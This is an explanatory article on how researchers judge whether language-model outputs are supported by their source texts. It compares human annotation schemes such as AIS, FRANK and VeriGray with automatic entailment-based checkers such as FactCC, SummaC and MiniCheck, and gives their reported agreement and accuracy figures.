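# Checking that model outputs are grounded in their sources when no gold mapping exists

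## What does it mean for an output to be grounded, and why is there no answer key?

People increasingly read documents through a language model, which turns a court file, a page of search results or a year of meeting minutes into a shorter text in new words. An output is grounded, or faithful, when its source (the document or documents it is supposed to rest on) supports every claim in it. Content that the source does not support is a hallucination. Checking copied text for hallucinations is mostly a matter of comparing it with the source. But when a model rewords, merges and infers, nobody has a record of which source words each output word came from, so the checker has to judge support without one.

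### Grounded and true

Groundedness concerns only how well an output fits its source. Factuality is whether the output is true of the world, and an output can have either property without the other.

Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, published a post on his own website ranking technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, citing a South Dakota championship that never took place. Within 24 hours, both Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking, as he recounted in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* (2026). Google's answer also cited the South Dakota win, according to the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story. That part of the answer was false, but it was grounded because Germain's page contained the claim.

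An output can also be true but not grounded in its source. One model's summary of a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as Conservative candidate for mayor of London placed the election in 2016. The year is correct, but the article never gives it, so Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, counted the date as a hallucination, though a factual one.

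True but unsupported text is common in real products. The New York Times asked Oumi, a startup that builds hallucination checkers, to analyse 4,326 Google searches that returned AI Overviews, the generated answers at the top of the results. In February 2026, 91% of the answers were correct, but the linked pages did not fully support 56% of those correct answers, up from 37% the previous October. Google objected that the test questions contain errors and do not resemble what people search for. A bigger problem is that Oumi used its own checker, validated by hand on a small sample, and compared each answer only with the fragments of web pages that the links pointed to. An answer supported by another paragraph of the same page would count as ungrounded. The exact percentage is therefore uncertain, but these problems are less likely to explain the rise, since Oumi ran the experiment at both dates.

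The word "hallucination" blurs the difference between text that the input does not support and text that is wrong. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces how the word's meaning widened from the first to the second. Many researchers still use separate terms for the two ideas. For example, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ContextCheck*, define factuality as consistency with world knowledge and faithfulness as consistency with a specified source.

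Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, put the difference into symbols. Write R for the text to check against, c for a claim in the output, and R ⊨ c for "R gives sufficient evidence for c". Then:

- an output is unfaithful if it contains any claim c for which R ⊨ c fails;
- an output is factually incorrect if it contains any claim c that R contradicts (R ⊨ ¬c), or any specific, checkable claim that is false.

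Their R was a short reference answer to a quiz question, but the first definition also applies to a source document. Under that definition, lacking support is a weaker failing than contradiction. When a user asked what year Yo-Yo Ma was inducted into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google's overview stated that there was no record of his induction, but linked to a page that listed him. Here the source contradicts the output, while the Goldsmith article only leaves out the year, but both outputs are ungrounded.

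### Copying, rewording and what a search can find

Anyone can check a quotation by searching the source for it. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) describes five kinds of output, ordered by how far they depart from quotation. Extractive output consists of whole passages copied from the source. Quoted output joins exact quotations with a few linking words. Paraphrased output changes the wording but keeps exactly the same information. Entailed output may also drop details and compress steps of reasoning, but it adds nothing. Abstractive output may include extra claims that have no citation. Summarization researchers use "abstractive" more loosely, for any output that generates new text instead of copying. The looser sense is more useful for checking, because text that isn't copied requires a different method.

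When an output quotes its source word for word, a program can do most of the checking. Worledge and colleagues located each quotation by string matching, or searching the source for the identical run of characters. The reader then only has to confirm that the quotation isn't taken out of context. If the text is reworded, the search finds no match, and someone must read both passages and decide whether the output fairly represents the source. In their experiments, people took up to three times as long to verify the more abstractive answers, and the share of properly cited sentences fell by as much as half. People also rated those answers up to 200% more useful, so restricting outputs to quotations would make them much less useful.

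Even text copied from a source can misrepresent it. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, had people inspect 1,600 summaries that 16 systems had assembled purely by extraction from news articles, and 30.3% had some problem of faithfulness in a broad sense. One summary joined "More than 200 climbers have died" and "to clean up the trash", from different sentences of an article about Mount Everest, which suggests that the climbers died collecting litter. They actually died trying to reach the summit. A string match would not catch this error, because every word appears in the article. Most of the 30.3% reflects the broad definition, which includes pronouns with nothing to refer to, missing context and slanted selection. At most 5% of the summaries had errors like the Everest one, where the source does not support what the summary conveys.

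Human summarisers do not only copy from the source either. *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala, 2026) compared human-written summaries with their articles in two standard collections, using 50 articles from each. In XSum, which pairs BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, 39% of the summary words had no match in the article. In CNN/DailyMail, whose summaries are longer and more literal, the figure was 17%.

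### The missing mapping

An answer key for grounding would be a gold mapping, a trusted record of which source words each part of the output came from. Researchers have tried to reconstruct such records after the fact. *Induction of Word and Phrase Alignments for Automatic Document Summarization* (2009) describes experiments on how well people can link the words and phrases of a human-written abstract to those of the document, and a statistical model that learns to make these links. Such links make sense where the abstract reuses or lightly alters the document's phrases, but less clearly where its content was inferred from the document.

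*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) introduced Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), a scheme for human annotators built on the test "According to the source, ...". An invented example from the paper shows the difficulty. The source gives the runtimes of the theatrical editions of *The Fellowship of the Ring*, *The Two Towers* and *The Return of the King* as 178, 179 and 201 minutes. The output reads, "The full run-time of 'The Lord of the Rings' trilogy is 558 minutes."

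The sum is right: 178 + 179 + 201 = 558. But the source doesn't contain the number 558, the word "trilogy" or the title *The Lord of the Rings*. The claim needs all three runtimes to support it. An annotator could map "558" to all three figures, but the mapping would look the same if the output had given 568. The two outputs differ only in whether the addition is correct, and no passage in the source contains that addition.

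The reader must also know that these three films make up the trilogy, which the source does not state, and assume that all three figures refer to the same kind of edition. Only the first is labelled "theatrical", and longer extended editions exist. Rashkin and colleagues accept arithmetic and other reasoning across several parts of a source, but they also told their annotators to assume nothing beyond what the text conveys. A lenient reader will accept 558, while a strict one may object to the assumption about editions, and it's hard to call either of them wrong.

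A language model produces each word from both its whole input and its training, and leaves no list of the passages that justify it. Even a complete record of how the model arrived at 558 would not settle how much background knowledge a reader may use in deciding whether the source supports that number.

### Why shared words are a poor guide

For years researchers graded summaries by their overlap with a reference summary, normally one that a person wrote. ROUGE, the standard score, counts the words and word sequences that the two share. BERTScore matches each token (a word or piece of a word) with tokens in the reference by similarity of meaning in context, so a synonym can earn credit. As Katwe and colleagues point out, both scores compare the summary with the reference, so the source does not enter the calculation.

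In 2020, Maynez and colleagues tested whether such scores still track how well an article supports its summary. They took 500 BBC articles with five one-sentence summaries of each, four from models and one from the BBC, and three trained annotators marked whatever the article did not support. The rank correlation between score and human judgment (1 for identical ordering, 0 for no relation) was 0.197 for ROUGE-1, which counts single words, and 0.190 for BERTScore. It was 0.431 for a model trained to recognise when one text follows from another, which is only moderate but more than double the correlation for either of the other two.

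The references are part of the explanation. Journalists write their opening sentences from what they know, and annotators found something absent from the article in 76.9% of the BBC's own summaries. A model that imitates these sentences also gets credit for the unsupported parts. The models in the study hallucinated about as often, in 73% to 79% of summaries, but over 90% of their additions were false, while the journalists' were presumably true. These rates are out of date because they come from 2020 systems, but the scores still have the same weakness. One of the models wrote that "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had been elected mayor, when Goldsmith had only just been chosen as a Conservative candidate. Its summary still got a ROUGE-1 score of 45.7 out of 100.

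Counting shared words still doesn't work when we compare the output with the source instead of a reference. In the film example, a correct "558" and an incorrect "568" share exactly the same words with the source, so they get the same score. High overlap is decent evidence that two texts have the same topic, but hallucinated summaries are usually on topic too.

### Entailment, claims and the arithmetic of agreement

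A checker needs to test for entailment. One text entails another when a reader who accepts the first would have to accept the second. Entailment can hold in only one direction. Given the assumptions about films and editions, the three runtimes entail the total, but the total does not entail the runtimes, because many other triples add up to 558. Maynez and colleagues note that a document always entails its own first sentence, so a system could score perfectly by copying that sentence every time, even though it might be useless as a summary.

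Checkers usually test entailment one claim at a time, where a claim is a statement that can be checked on its own. Isolating a claim may take work. In an example from Yin and colleagues, a checker can't test the sentence "Its body is made of titanium" without first identifying the particular phone in an earlier sentence that "its" refers to.

Rashkin and colleagues adopt the conjunctive rule, under which one unsupported claim makes the whole output ungrounded. Outputs with several claims can easily fail this test. In Oumi's February data, the cited pages supported 67% of the individual claims, but only 39% of the overviews were both correct and fully supported.

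Precision and recall measure how well a checker finds unsupported claims. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct, and recall is the share of the unsupported claims that it flags. Suppose 10 of 100 claims lack support, and a checker flags 12 claims, 8 of them correctly. Its precision is 8/12, or 67%, and its recall is 8/10, or 80%.

For agreement between two judges the usual statistic is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for luck:

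κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the judges agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each gave verdicts at random at their usual rates. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. The correction matters because most claims in a decent summary are supported. Two judges who each accept 90% of claims would agree on 82% of them by chance, so if they actually agree on 90%, kappa is only 0.44.

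Valjakka and colleagues obtained a kappa of 0.808 between two people who independently labelled 300 quiz answers for factual correctness. They then gave the same kind of work to language models. When GPT-5.4 was prompted to judge whether a short reference answer supported the response, it reached a kappa of only 0.021 with the human labels on one set of 300 answers. It flagged 144 answers that the human annotator had accepted, apparently mostly because they added details that the reference lacked. When prompted to judge factual correctness instead, it reached 0.619 on the same answers. This was the most extreme case in the study, and Claude Opus 4.7 hardly changed (0.693 to 0.706). Still, anyone who reads a reported accuracy for a hallucination checker needs to know whether the labels mark groundedness or factual correctness.

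### Three ways to check without a key

Without a gold mapping, the most direct check is to have a person read both texts and decide whether it would be fair to say "According to the source, ..." followed by the output. AIS formalizes this judgment as a procedure.

Automatic verifiers address a narrower question, whether the source entails the claim. Some are natural language inference (NLI) models, trained to classify whether one text entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. Others are LLM judges, general-purpose large language models that are given the source and the claim and asked for a verdict.

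Citation audits check whether each passage a system cites supports the sentence it is attached to. Their versions of the two measures are citation recall, the share of statements needing support that get it from their citations, and citation precision, the share of citations that support the statement they accompany. Someone or something still has to judge each pair of passage and sentence, and when the judge is a model, the usual test of its reliability is to compare its verdicts with those of people.

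## How do human annotators decide whether a source supports a sentence?

Automatic checkers are judged against human verdicts, so it matters how people reach them. Two careful readers can disagree about whether a source supports an output, either because they understand the output differently or because they bring different background knowledge to the source. Rashkin and colleagues (journal version 2023) designed AIS mainly to remove the first kind of disagreement.

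### From a reply to a checkable statement

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to name George Harrison's first solo album, and it answers *Wonderwall Music*, from November 1968. The user then asks how old Harrison was when it came out, and the chatbot replies, "he was 25 years old". No source can support that reply when it is read in isolation, because it doesn't say who "he" is.

AIS starts from the standalone proposition, a declarative sentence that a reader can interpret knowing only when it was said. "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" qualifies because the date it was said is enough to fix its meaning. "He was 25 years old" doesn't qualify, and neither does "George Harrison was 25 years old", which doesn't specify the point in his life it describes.

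The annotator rewrites the reply as a standalone proposition, called its explicature, which keeps the meaning the reply had in the conversation but makes sense without the conversation. Here the explicature is "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released". The fragment "25 years old" would have the same explicature. Rashkin and colleagues write E(c, s) for the explicature of a sentence s in a context c, which consists of the preceding conversation and the time t. Some replies have no explicature. If the system had answered "the band was The Beatles", E(c, s) would be NULL, because no band had come up and nobody could tell which one the reply meant.

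The next step is to test whether P, the part of the source that the system points to, supports the explicature. For example, P might be a Wikipedia paragraph that gives Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and dates his debut album to November 1968. P supports the explicature if a "generic hearer" would, with a chosen level of confidence, agree with the statement "According to P, George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released". The hearer has to work out that Harrison turned 25 in February 1968 and was still 25 that November.

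In the full definition, a sentence s in context c is attributable to identified sources if and only if:

1. the system supplies P, one or more parts of some larger collection of texts, along with s;
2. a reader can interpret s in c, so E(c, s) is not NULL;
3. E(c, s) is a standalone proposition;
4. a generic hearer would affirm "According to P, E(c, s)", taking E(c, s) as uttered at time t.

The third condition excludes questions and commands. If the system adds "Have you heard that album?", the meaning is clear, but nobody can affirm a question. The conditions don't require the output to be relevant. One user asked in what era the British Invasion in music happened, and the model listed the bands at its forefront. Annotators correctly marked the reply as attributable because the source named those bands.

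### Why the source stays hidden at first

Rashkin and colleagues reduced the definition to two yes-or-no questions, so annotators don't have to learn the term "explicature". The annotator first sees the output, with any preceding conversation but without the source, and decides whether all of the output is understandable. If so, the annotator then sees the source and decides whether it fully supports everything in the output.

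Annotators answer the first question without seeing the source, because people fill in missing information without noticing. One summary began with "The former England rugby star" and never named him. Someone who has just read the article will supply the name and judge the sentence as if it were there, but a person who relies on the summary may never see the article.

Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, found the same habit in annotators who could see the article throughout. When two of three annotators reported that a pronoun or other reference had a wrong or missing antecedent and the third disagreed, the third saw no error at all 69.7% of the time. The instructions had described this situation, so clearer instructions alone are unlikely to solve the problem.

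On the second question, the AIS instructions are strict. Under the conjunctive rule, annotators check every part of the output, and they ask whether the writer of the source would accept the output as an accurate account. If the source gives 1904 as the year the New York subway opened, an output that gives "late 1904" fails. Annotators can disagree about names. When a passage on awards referred only to "she" and "Veneman", three of the five annotators rejected an output about Ann Veneman and two accepted it.

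Annotators could also flag and skip an item, for example if the text was corrupted or judging it required expert knowledge. This keeps the ratings cleaner, but it means the agreement figures apply to documents that a lay reader can follow.

### What the study found

Rashkin and colleagues had nine full-time annotators in Hyderabad rate 200 outputs per model, from two collections of conversational questions, one of news summaries and one of table captions. The annotators had no background in linguistics, so the project trained them for the task, beginning with a pilot in which they had to justify each answer in writing. Five of them rated each item, and the majority verdict counted.

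One comparison shows that annotators' ratings reflect whether a source supports an answer. Of the conversational answers they could understand, annotators rated 87.2% as attributable when the model could read the relevant document, and 21.8% when a model of the same design could not.

For the CNN/DailyMail news summaries, the results were:

| Who or what wrote the summary | Understandable (%) | Attributable, among the understandable (%) |
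|---|---|---|
| Extractive model | 90.0 | 99.4 |
| Hybrid model that can copy or generate | 90.0 | 97.8 |
| Abstractive model | 90.0 | 87.2 |
| People (the reference summaries) | 86.0 | 54.1 |

The last column leaves out summaries that failed the first question, so only about 78% of the abstractive model's summaries passed both. The extractive model's near-perfect score also excludes such failures. Sentences copied out of an article often contain pronouns with nothing to refer to, and these sentences fail the first question under AIS. The models date from 2017 to 2020, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. Models that copied more had more support for their summaries, as one would expect if the method works.

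The human-written references scored worst by far because the journalists who wrote them drew on more than the article. The BBC's own summaries did badly in the study by Maynez and colleagues for much the same reason. The CNN/DailyMail references are highlights that journalists wrote to accompany an article, and readers would have seen them next to its headline and pictures. In one reference, the journalist wrote that the football club Blackpool were bottom of the Championship. The article never gives the club's position, but the journalist may have assumed that sports readers knew it. Under the conjunctive rule, a summary fails if it contains even one such addition.

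The references in one of the conversational collections did even worse, at 15.6%. Their writers had been free to chat. For example, one response to a question about Kentucky began by mentioning the writer's parents.

### Consistent, but lenient

Rashkin and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as Cohen's kappa does but can handle more than two raters. On the support question, alpha ranged from 0.69 for news summaries to 0.79 for one of the conversational collections. Annotators agreed less on whether a summary was understandable, with an alpha of 0.46.

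Two of the paper's authors then acted as experts and rated 50 news summaries and 50 conversational answers, first separately and then by discussion until they reached a consensus. On the support question, alpha between the individual annotators and this consensus was 0.61 for summaries and 0.54 for answers. On whether the summaries were understandable, it was −0.04, no better than chance.

When the text was vague, the experts tended to be critical and the annotators lenient. Most disagreements over whether a source supported a conversational answer were about names, as in the Veneman case. The annotators were more willing than the experts to assume that a surname in the source belonged to the person named in the output.

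Taking the majority of five ratings doesn't fix this, because a majority vote corrects one annotator's mistake but not leniency that most of the annotators share. The exact size of the gap is uncertain, though, because the experts had helped write the rules and rated only 100 items.

A Cohen's kappa in the 0.7s may be roughly typical when annotators give a yes-or-no answer on whether a source supports a sentence. In *Attribute or Abstain* (2024), a study of answers and summaries based on long documents, two of the authors labelled 200 items from each of three collections and reached a kappa of 0.74 to 0.77.

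Rating outputs is slow. By the end of the study, annotators took about 73 seconds to rate a conversational answer and 264 seconds to rate a summary. Five ratings of one summary therefore took 22 minutes, and 200 summaries from a single model took about 73 hours. In the pilot, when annotators also wrote justifications, a summary took 687 seconds. Some of the speedup came from practice, but Rashkin and colleagues attribute most of it to dropping the justifications.

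### Asking for more than yes or no

A "no" under AIS doesn't tell anyone whether the source contradicts the output or is merely silent. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models*, separate the two with a scheme they call AttrScore. The annotator compares one statement with one reference and picks a label:

- attributable, if the reference fully supports the statement;
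- extrapolatory, if the reference lacks the information needed to confirm it;
- contradictory, if the statement conflicts with the reference.

For example, a search engine put Germany's 2020 unemployment rate at 4.31% but cited a page that listed 3.81%, so the statement is contradictory. It also gave a petrol price for California but cited a passage that contained only the national average, so that statement is extrapolatory. The distinction is useful because a contradicted statement needs correcting, while an unsupported one may only need a better source.

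However, a single label cannot describe a sentence that is half contradicted and half unsupported, and it gives no credit for partial support. Some evaluations, such as the TREC campaigns for testing search systems, instead grade support as full, partial or none. The printed version of the AttrScore guidelines swaps the definitions of "extrapolatory" and "contradictory", although its worked examples are right.

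FRANK, the scheme from Pagnoni and colleagues, asks what kind of mistake the writer made. The annotator decides whether each sentence is consistent with the article and, if it isn't, chooses among seven error types. Suppose the article reports that the US regulator, the FDA, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019:

- If the summary has the FDA rejecting the vaccine, that is a predicate error.
- If it has the FDA approving a COVID-19 vaccine in 2019, that is an entity error.
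- If it moves the Ebola approval to 2014, that is a circumstance error.

The other types cover bad references, false links between statements, information from outside the article, and grammar so broken that the sentence means nothing. Knowing the type of error is useful for repairing a model, but annotators find it harder to agree on. Agreement among three crowd workers, measured by chance-corrected kappa, was 0.58 for whether a sentence had an error and 0.39 for the type of error.

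The majority of the three did agree closely with one expert, with a kappa of 0.86. This figure isn't comparable with the much lower AIS result, because Pagnoni and colleagues compared a majority vote with the expert, while Rashkin and colleagues compared individual annotators.

Pagnoni and colleagues also tried having people rate whole summaries on a scale, but dropped it because annotators agreed less and the ratings didn't show where the errors were. Under the guidelines for *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), annotators still score faithfulness from 1 to 5, and they may consult credible outside references for general knowledge that the source assumes. A score for a whole text may also average over its errors, a bias that *Averaging Bias* (2026) examines.

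### Marking the words and giving reasons

FRANK labels whole sentences, so it doesn't show which words contain the error. In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) had annotators mark spans, or runs of words, in each summary. Annotators gave each span a label and a note explaining it, and were encouraged to link the span to the relevant source passage. An "unwanted" span is a clear hallucination that either contradicts the source or adds something neither supported nor factual. A "benign" span is also a clear hallucination, but common sense, logic or world knowledge supports it. A span is "questionable" if people may disagree about whether it is a hallucination.

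Bao and colleagues used 11 annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, who still found it difficult to judge whether a source supported a summary. Their agreement was sometimes as low as 0 when they worked independently, but it rose considerably after they discussed their differences. Agreement (alpha) was 0.748 for the clear-cut labels and 0.58 when "questionable" counted as a separate category. Bao and colleagues chose summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed, so ordinary summaries would probably be easier to judge.

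Annotators who mark spans must also decide where an error begins and ends. They often mark a whole phrase that contains the error instead of the smallest unsupported part, according to *Enoki* (2026). Huang and Lane (2026), in *SHAM-Bench*, pooled six collections with human span labels and found ambiguous boundaries and noisy labels. Agreement can be much higher, as in *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a collection of Arabic answers in which experts marked erroneous spans and wrote explanations. Their spans overlapped closely with those of reviewers, with a character-level F1 (which combines precision and recall) of 0.88. But the experts were checking answers against reference answers, which is simpler than searching a document for support.

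Annotators spend much of their time finding the evidence, so some projects give them software that highlights likely passages. In *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2025) found that showing people the supporting sentences made them faster and more accurate at verifying answers. Highlighting helps less when the claim has no support, because the annotator still has to read the rest of the source to be sure of that.

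### How much may the reader know?

None of these additions settles how much background knowledge an annotator may use. AIS leaves this to the "generic hearer", and Rashkin and colleagues acknowledge that real annotators differ in culture and expertise. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) object in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* that this makes the labels inconsistent. In their example, an article mentions the golfer Jack Nicklaus winning green jackets, and the summary credits him with winning the Masters Tournament. An annotator who knows that Masters winners receive a green jacket will find the summary fully supported, but one who doesn't has no way to tell.

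Their scheme, VeriGray, gives such cases a label of their own. Write D for the source, E for outside knowledge and s for the sentence. The annotator follows a decision tree:

1. If s states no fact, it is No-Fact.
2. If D entails s, it is supported, either explicitly or implicitly.
3. If D entails that s is false, it is Contradicting.
4. If D alone does not entail s but D and E together do, it is Out-Dependent.
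5. If none of these applies, it is Fabricated.

Annotators label a sentence Ambiguous if it can be read in ways that lead to different labels. They must justify the more contentious labels. For a contradicted or fabricated sentence, they give evidence from the source and explain their reasoning, and for an Out-Dependent sentence, they give the URL of a reliable page.

The earlier film example, where the source supports the total of 558 minutes only with some outside knowledge of the trilogy, shows the effect of these choices. Rashkin and colleagues offer it as a hard case without giving a verdict. Going by each scheme's definitions, the correct total and a wrong total of 568 would get these labels:

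| Scheme | 558 minutes | 568 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| AIS, from Rashkin and colleagues | Yes from a lenient reader, no from a strict one | No |
| AttrScore, from Yue and colleagues | Attributable, or extrapolatory if strict | Contradictory, or extrapolatory if strict |
| FRANK, from Pagnoni and colleagues | No error, or outside information if strict | Probably an entity error |
| FaithBench, from Bao and colleagues | Benign | Unwanted |
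| VeriGray, from Ding and colleagues | Out-Dependent | Fabricated |

A strict AIS annotator answers "no" for both totals, although only 568 is wrong. AttrScore has the same problem if the annotator won't assume that these three films make up the trilogy, because the source then neither confirms nor contradicts either total. FaithBench separates the two, but its annotators would still have to decide whether to mark "558", "trilogy" or the whole sentence. VeriGray also separates them, and it records why 558 is doubtful. Taken literally, its definitions make 568 Fabricated, because the source contradicts that total only with the help of an outside fact. That label is a little odd, since most people would call the wrong total a contradiction.

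VeriGray's precise labels took a lot of work to produce. Two graduate students who had published research on trustworthy AI labelled 2,044 sentences, searching the web whenever the source wasn't enough. About 15% of the sentences were contradicted or fabricated, and another 9% were Out-Dependent. Users of the labels still have to decide whether Out-Dependent sentences count as grounded. If they don't, the share of ungrounded sentences rises from about 15% to about 24%.

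## How do entailment-based metrics decide support, and how accurate are they?

Human annotation is slow, so researchers have tried using models to judge support instead. An NLI model takes two texts, called the premise and the hypothesis, and returns a probability for each of three labels. To check an output, the source can be used as the premise and the output as the hypothesis. But early NLI models were trained on pairs of single sentences, and they did barely better than chance when the premise was a whole news article. Among the later methods that tried to fix this, FactCC, SummaC and the question-answering metrics are now used mostly as baselines, while small trained checkers and prompted LLM judges are still being developed.

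### Training on manufactured errors

Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, trained a checker for news summaries called FactCC. No large labelled collection existed to train it on, so they made one by taking single sentences from news articles and changing them by rule. They translated some sentences into another language and back to produce paraphrases, which they labelled correct. In others, they swapped a name, number or pronoun, or added or removed a "not", and labelled the results incorrect. In one example, a $12.6 million lien on a house became a $3.45 million lien. They used about a million such examples to train BERT, an early language model, to decide whether a sentence was consistent with an article.

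On 503 sentences from real summaries, which Kryściński and colleagues labelled themselves, FactCC had a balanced accuracy of 74%. The same model trained on a standard entailment collection had 52%. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to the two kinds of claim:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of supported claims accepted + share of unsupported claims flagged)

About 85% of the sentences in this collection were supported, so a program that accepted every sentence would have an accuracy of about 85%. Its balanced accuracy would be only 50%, because it would catch none of the unsupported sentences.

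FactCC mainly learned to recognise the errors that the rules produce. Most of its mistakes involved violations of common sense, which people spot easily but are hard to generate with rules. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) later tested it on six collections of labelled summaries. FactCC scored 76% on the collection that came with it, but only 59% on the FRANK summaries and 58% on the BBC summaries that Maynez and colleagues had labelled.

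### Comparing sentence with sentence

Laban and colleagues thought the NLI models were good enough and that people were giving them texts of the wrong length. In their main example, given a whole document and a three-sentence summary, an NLI model assigned a probability of 0.91 that the document entailed the summary, even though nothing in the document supported the third sentence.

They split both texts into sentences and ran the model on every pair. Write Eᵢⱼ for the probability that source sentence i entails output sentence j. For the same example, the model gave these values:

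| | Output sentence 1 | Output sentence 2 | Output sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Source sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest in the column | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The simpler version of SummaC takes the highest value in each column, which is the best support that any one source sentence gives, and averages these values over the N output sentences:

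score = (1/N) Σⱼ maxᵢ Eᵢⱼ

Here the score is (0.98 + 0.99 + 0.04) / 3 = 0.67. Without the third sentence it would be 0.985. Unlike a single probability for the whole text, the matrix also shows which sentence caused the low score.

The average can hide an error in a longer output. If nine sentences score 0.98 and one scores 0.04, the average is 0.89, although under the conjunctive rule this output is just as ungrounded as the three-sentence one. Using the lowest score instead would catch the error, but it would also reject a good output whenever the model wrongly gave one sentence a low score.

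SummaC's second version replaces the maximum with a small trained component that uses every value in the column, so a single outlier matters less. Its balanced accuracy over the six collections was 74.4%, compared with 72.1% for the simpler version and 69.4% for the best earlier method. The share of unsupported summaries ranged from 9% to 93% across the collections, and Laban and colleagues tuned the cutoff between "supported" and "unsupported" separately for each one.

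### When the evidence is in several places

Taking the maximum over single sentences works only if one source sentence is enough to support the claim. For the earlier claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes, the source might give the three runtimes in separate sentences. None of them entails the total, so a good NLI model might return 0.02, 0.03 and 0.02. The maximum is 0.03, so SummaC rejects the claim. It would reject a false total of 568 minutes for the same reason. The formula can't combine evidence from different rows of the matrix, so it can't distinguish a correct inference from an incorrect one.

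Kryściński and colleagues had argued in 2019 that comparing single sentences was insufficient, because a summary sentence may merge several parts of the source. Laban and colleagues tried larger blocks of source text for the same reason. With an NLI model trained on one standard collection, the simpler version of SummaC scored 57% when the premise was the whole document, 70% with single sentences and 71% with pairs of sentences. But with a better-trained NLI model, it scored 73%, 72% and 73%. Splitting the source therefore seems to have helped mainly because the weaker model couldn't handle long premises. The test was also unlikely to reveal the drawbacks of splitting, since summarizers of that period mostly paraphrased single sentences.

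If all three runtimes are in the same premise, the model has the evidence it needs, though it still has to add them up. Pairs of neighbouring sentences would not be enough here, because each pair would leave out at least one runtime.

By 2022, larger NLI models did about as well on whole passages as SummaC did by splitting them into pieces. *TRUE* (Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022) compared 12 metrics on 11 collections of summaries, dialogue, paraphrases and fact-checking claims, where between 18% and 90% of the texts were unsupported, depending on the collection. The measure was ROC AUC, the chance that a metric scores a randomly chosen supported text above a randomly chosen unsupported one, so guessing gets 50%. An 11-billion-parameter NLI model given the whole source at once averaged 81.5%, and SummaC averaged 81.4%. FactCC scored 66.7%, below BERTScore's 71.4%.

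The three best metrics still missed some subtle errors. According to one source, "philately" is the English version of a French word that Georges Herpin coined. The output described "philately" as a French word, and none of the three metrics detected the mistake.

AutoAIS uses an NLI model of this kind in place of human AIS judgments. The model takes a passage and a statement and returns 1 if the passage entails the statement and 0 otherwise. A system's score is the average over many statements. Bohnet, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Attributed Question Answering*, used AutoAIS to grade systems that answer a question and cite a supporting paragraph. They doubted that anyone could write an adequate answer key for this task, because a question may have several acceptable answers and many paragraphs may support each one. AutoAIS correlated strongly with human ratings, and they recommended it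 for use during development, but kept human ratings as the final measure.

A metric can correlate strongly with human scores and still give unreliable individual verdicts. Gao and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, found a correlation of 0.74 between AutoAIS and human scores, but AutoAIS tended to accept sentences that people had marked as unsupported. A newer NLI model doesn't necessarily match human judgment better. *Attribute First, then Generate* (2024) reports that, in one comparison, the NLI model from the TRUE project agreed with human annotators more closely than TrueTeacher, its intended successor.

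AlignScore, from 2023, compares the output with chunks of the source, which are longer than single sentences but shorter than whole documents. According to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024), the chunks are about 350 tokens long, and AlignScore scores each output sentence against every chunk. It then averages each sentence's highest score, as SummaC does. Its model was trained on seven kinds of task, including entailment, question answering and paraphrase. Three runtimes in the same paragraph would probably fall in one chunk, but if they were pages apart, AlignScore would have the same problem as SummaC.

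### Checking by question and answer

Other metrics, including QuestEval, Q² and QAFactEval, generate questions instead of testing entailment directly. For example, if a summary says that Phyllis Schlafly died at 87 but the article says 92, one model picks out "87" and generates the question "How old was Schlafly when she died?" Another model answers it from the article, and the mismatch lowers the score. Q² averaged 80.7% in the comparison by Honovich and colleagues, and averaging it with the two NLI methods raised the result to 86.0%, so the approaches make partly different mistakes. But a summary with one subtle error can still score well if most of the generated questions have the same answer in both texts. The method is also slow. In tests by Laban and colleagues, QuestEval processed 23 documents a minute, while SummaC processed more than 430.

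### Teaching a small model to combine sentences

In *MiniCheck* (2024), Tang, Laban and Durrett also manufactured errors, but they designed their examples to require combining evidence. They had GPT-3.5 break a claim into separate facts. For each fact, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support it only when read together. To support the claim about George Harrison's age, for example, one sentence could give his date of birth and the other the date of the album. GPT-4 then wrote a document containing all these sentences, which supports the claim, and other documents that each leave out one sentence and usually do not support it. The model therefore trains on nearly identical documents with opposite labels and has to learn which detail matters.

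The second half of the data started from real news articles. GPT-4 summarised parts of an article. The researchers then removed source sentences one at a time and had GPT-4 check which facts still had support. In all, they made 14,000 examples and added 21,000 from an existing entailment collection. When three of the researchers checked 80 examples, they agreed with about 79% of the automatic labels. The data still helped, because without it the main model's average balanced accuracy fell from 74.7% to 59.9%.

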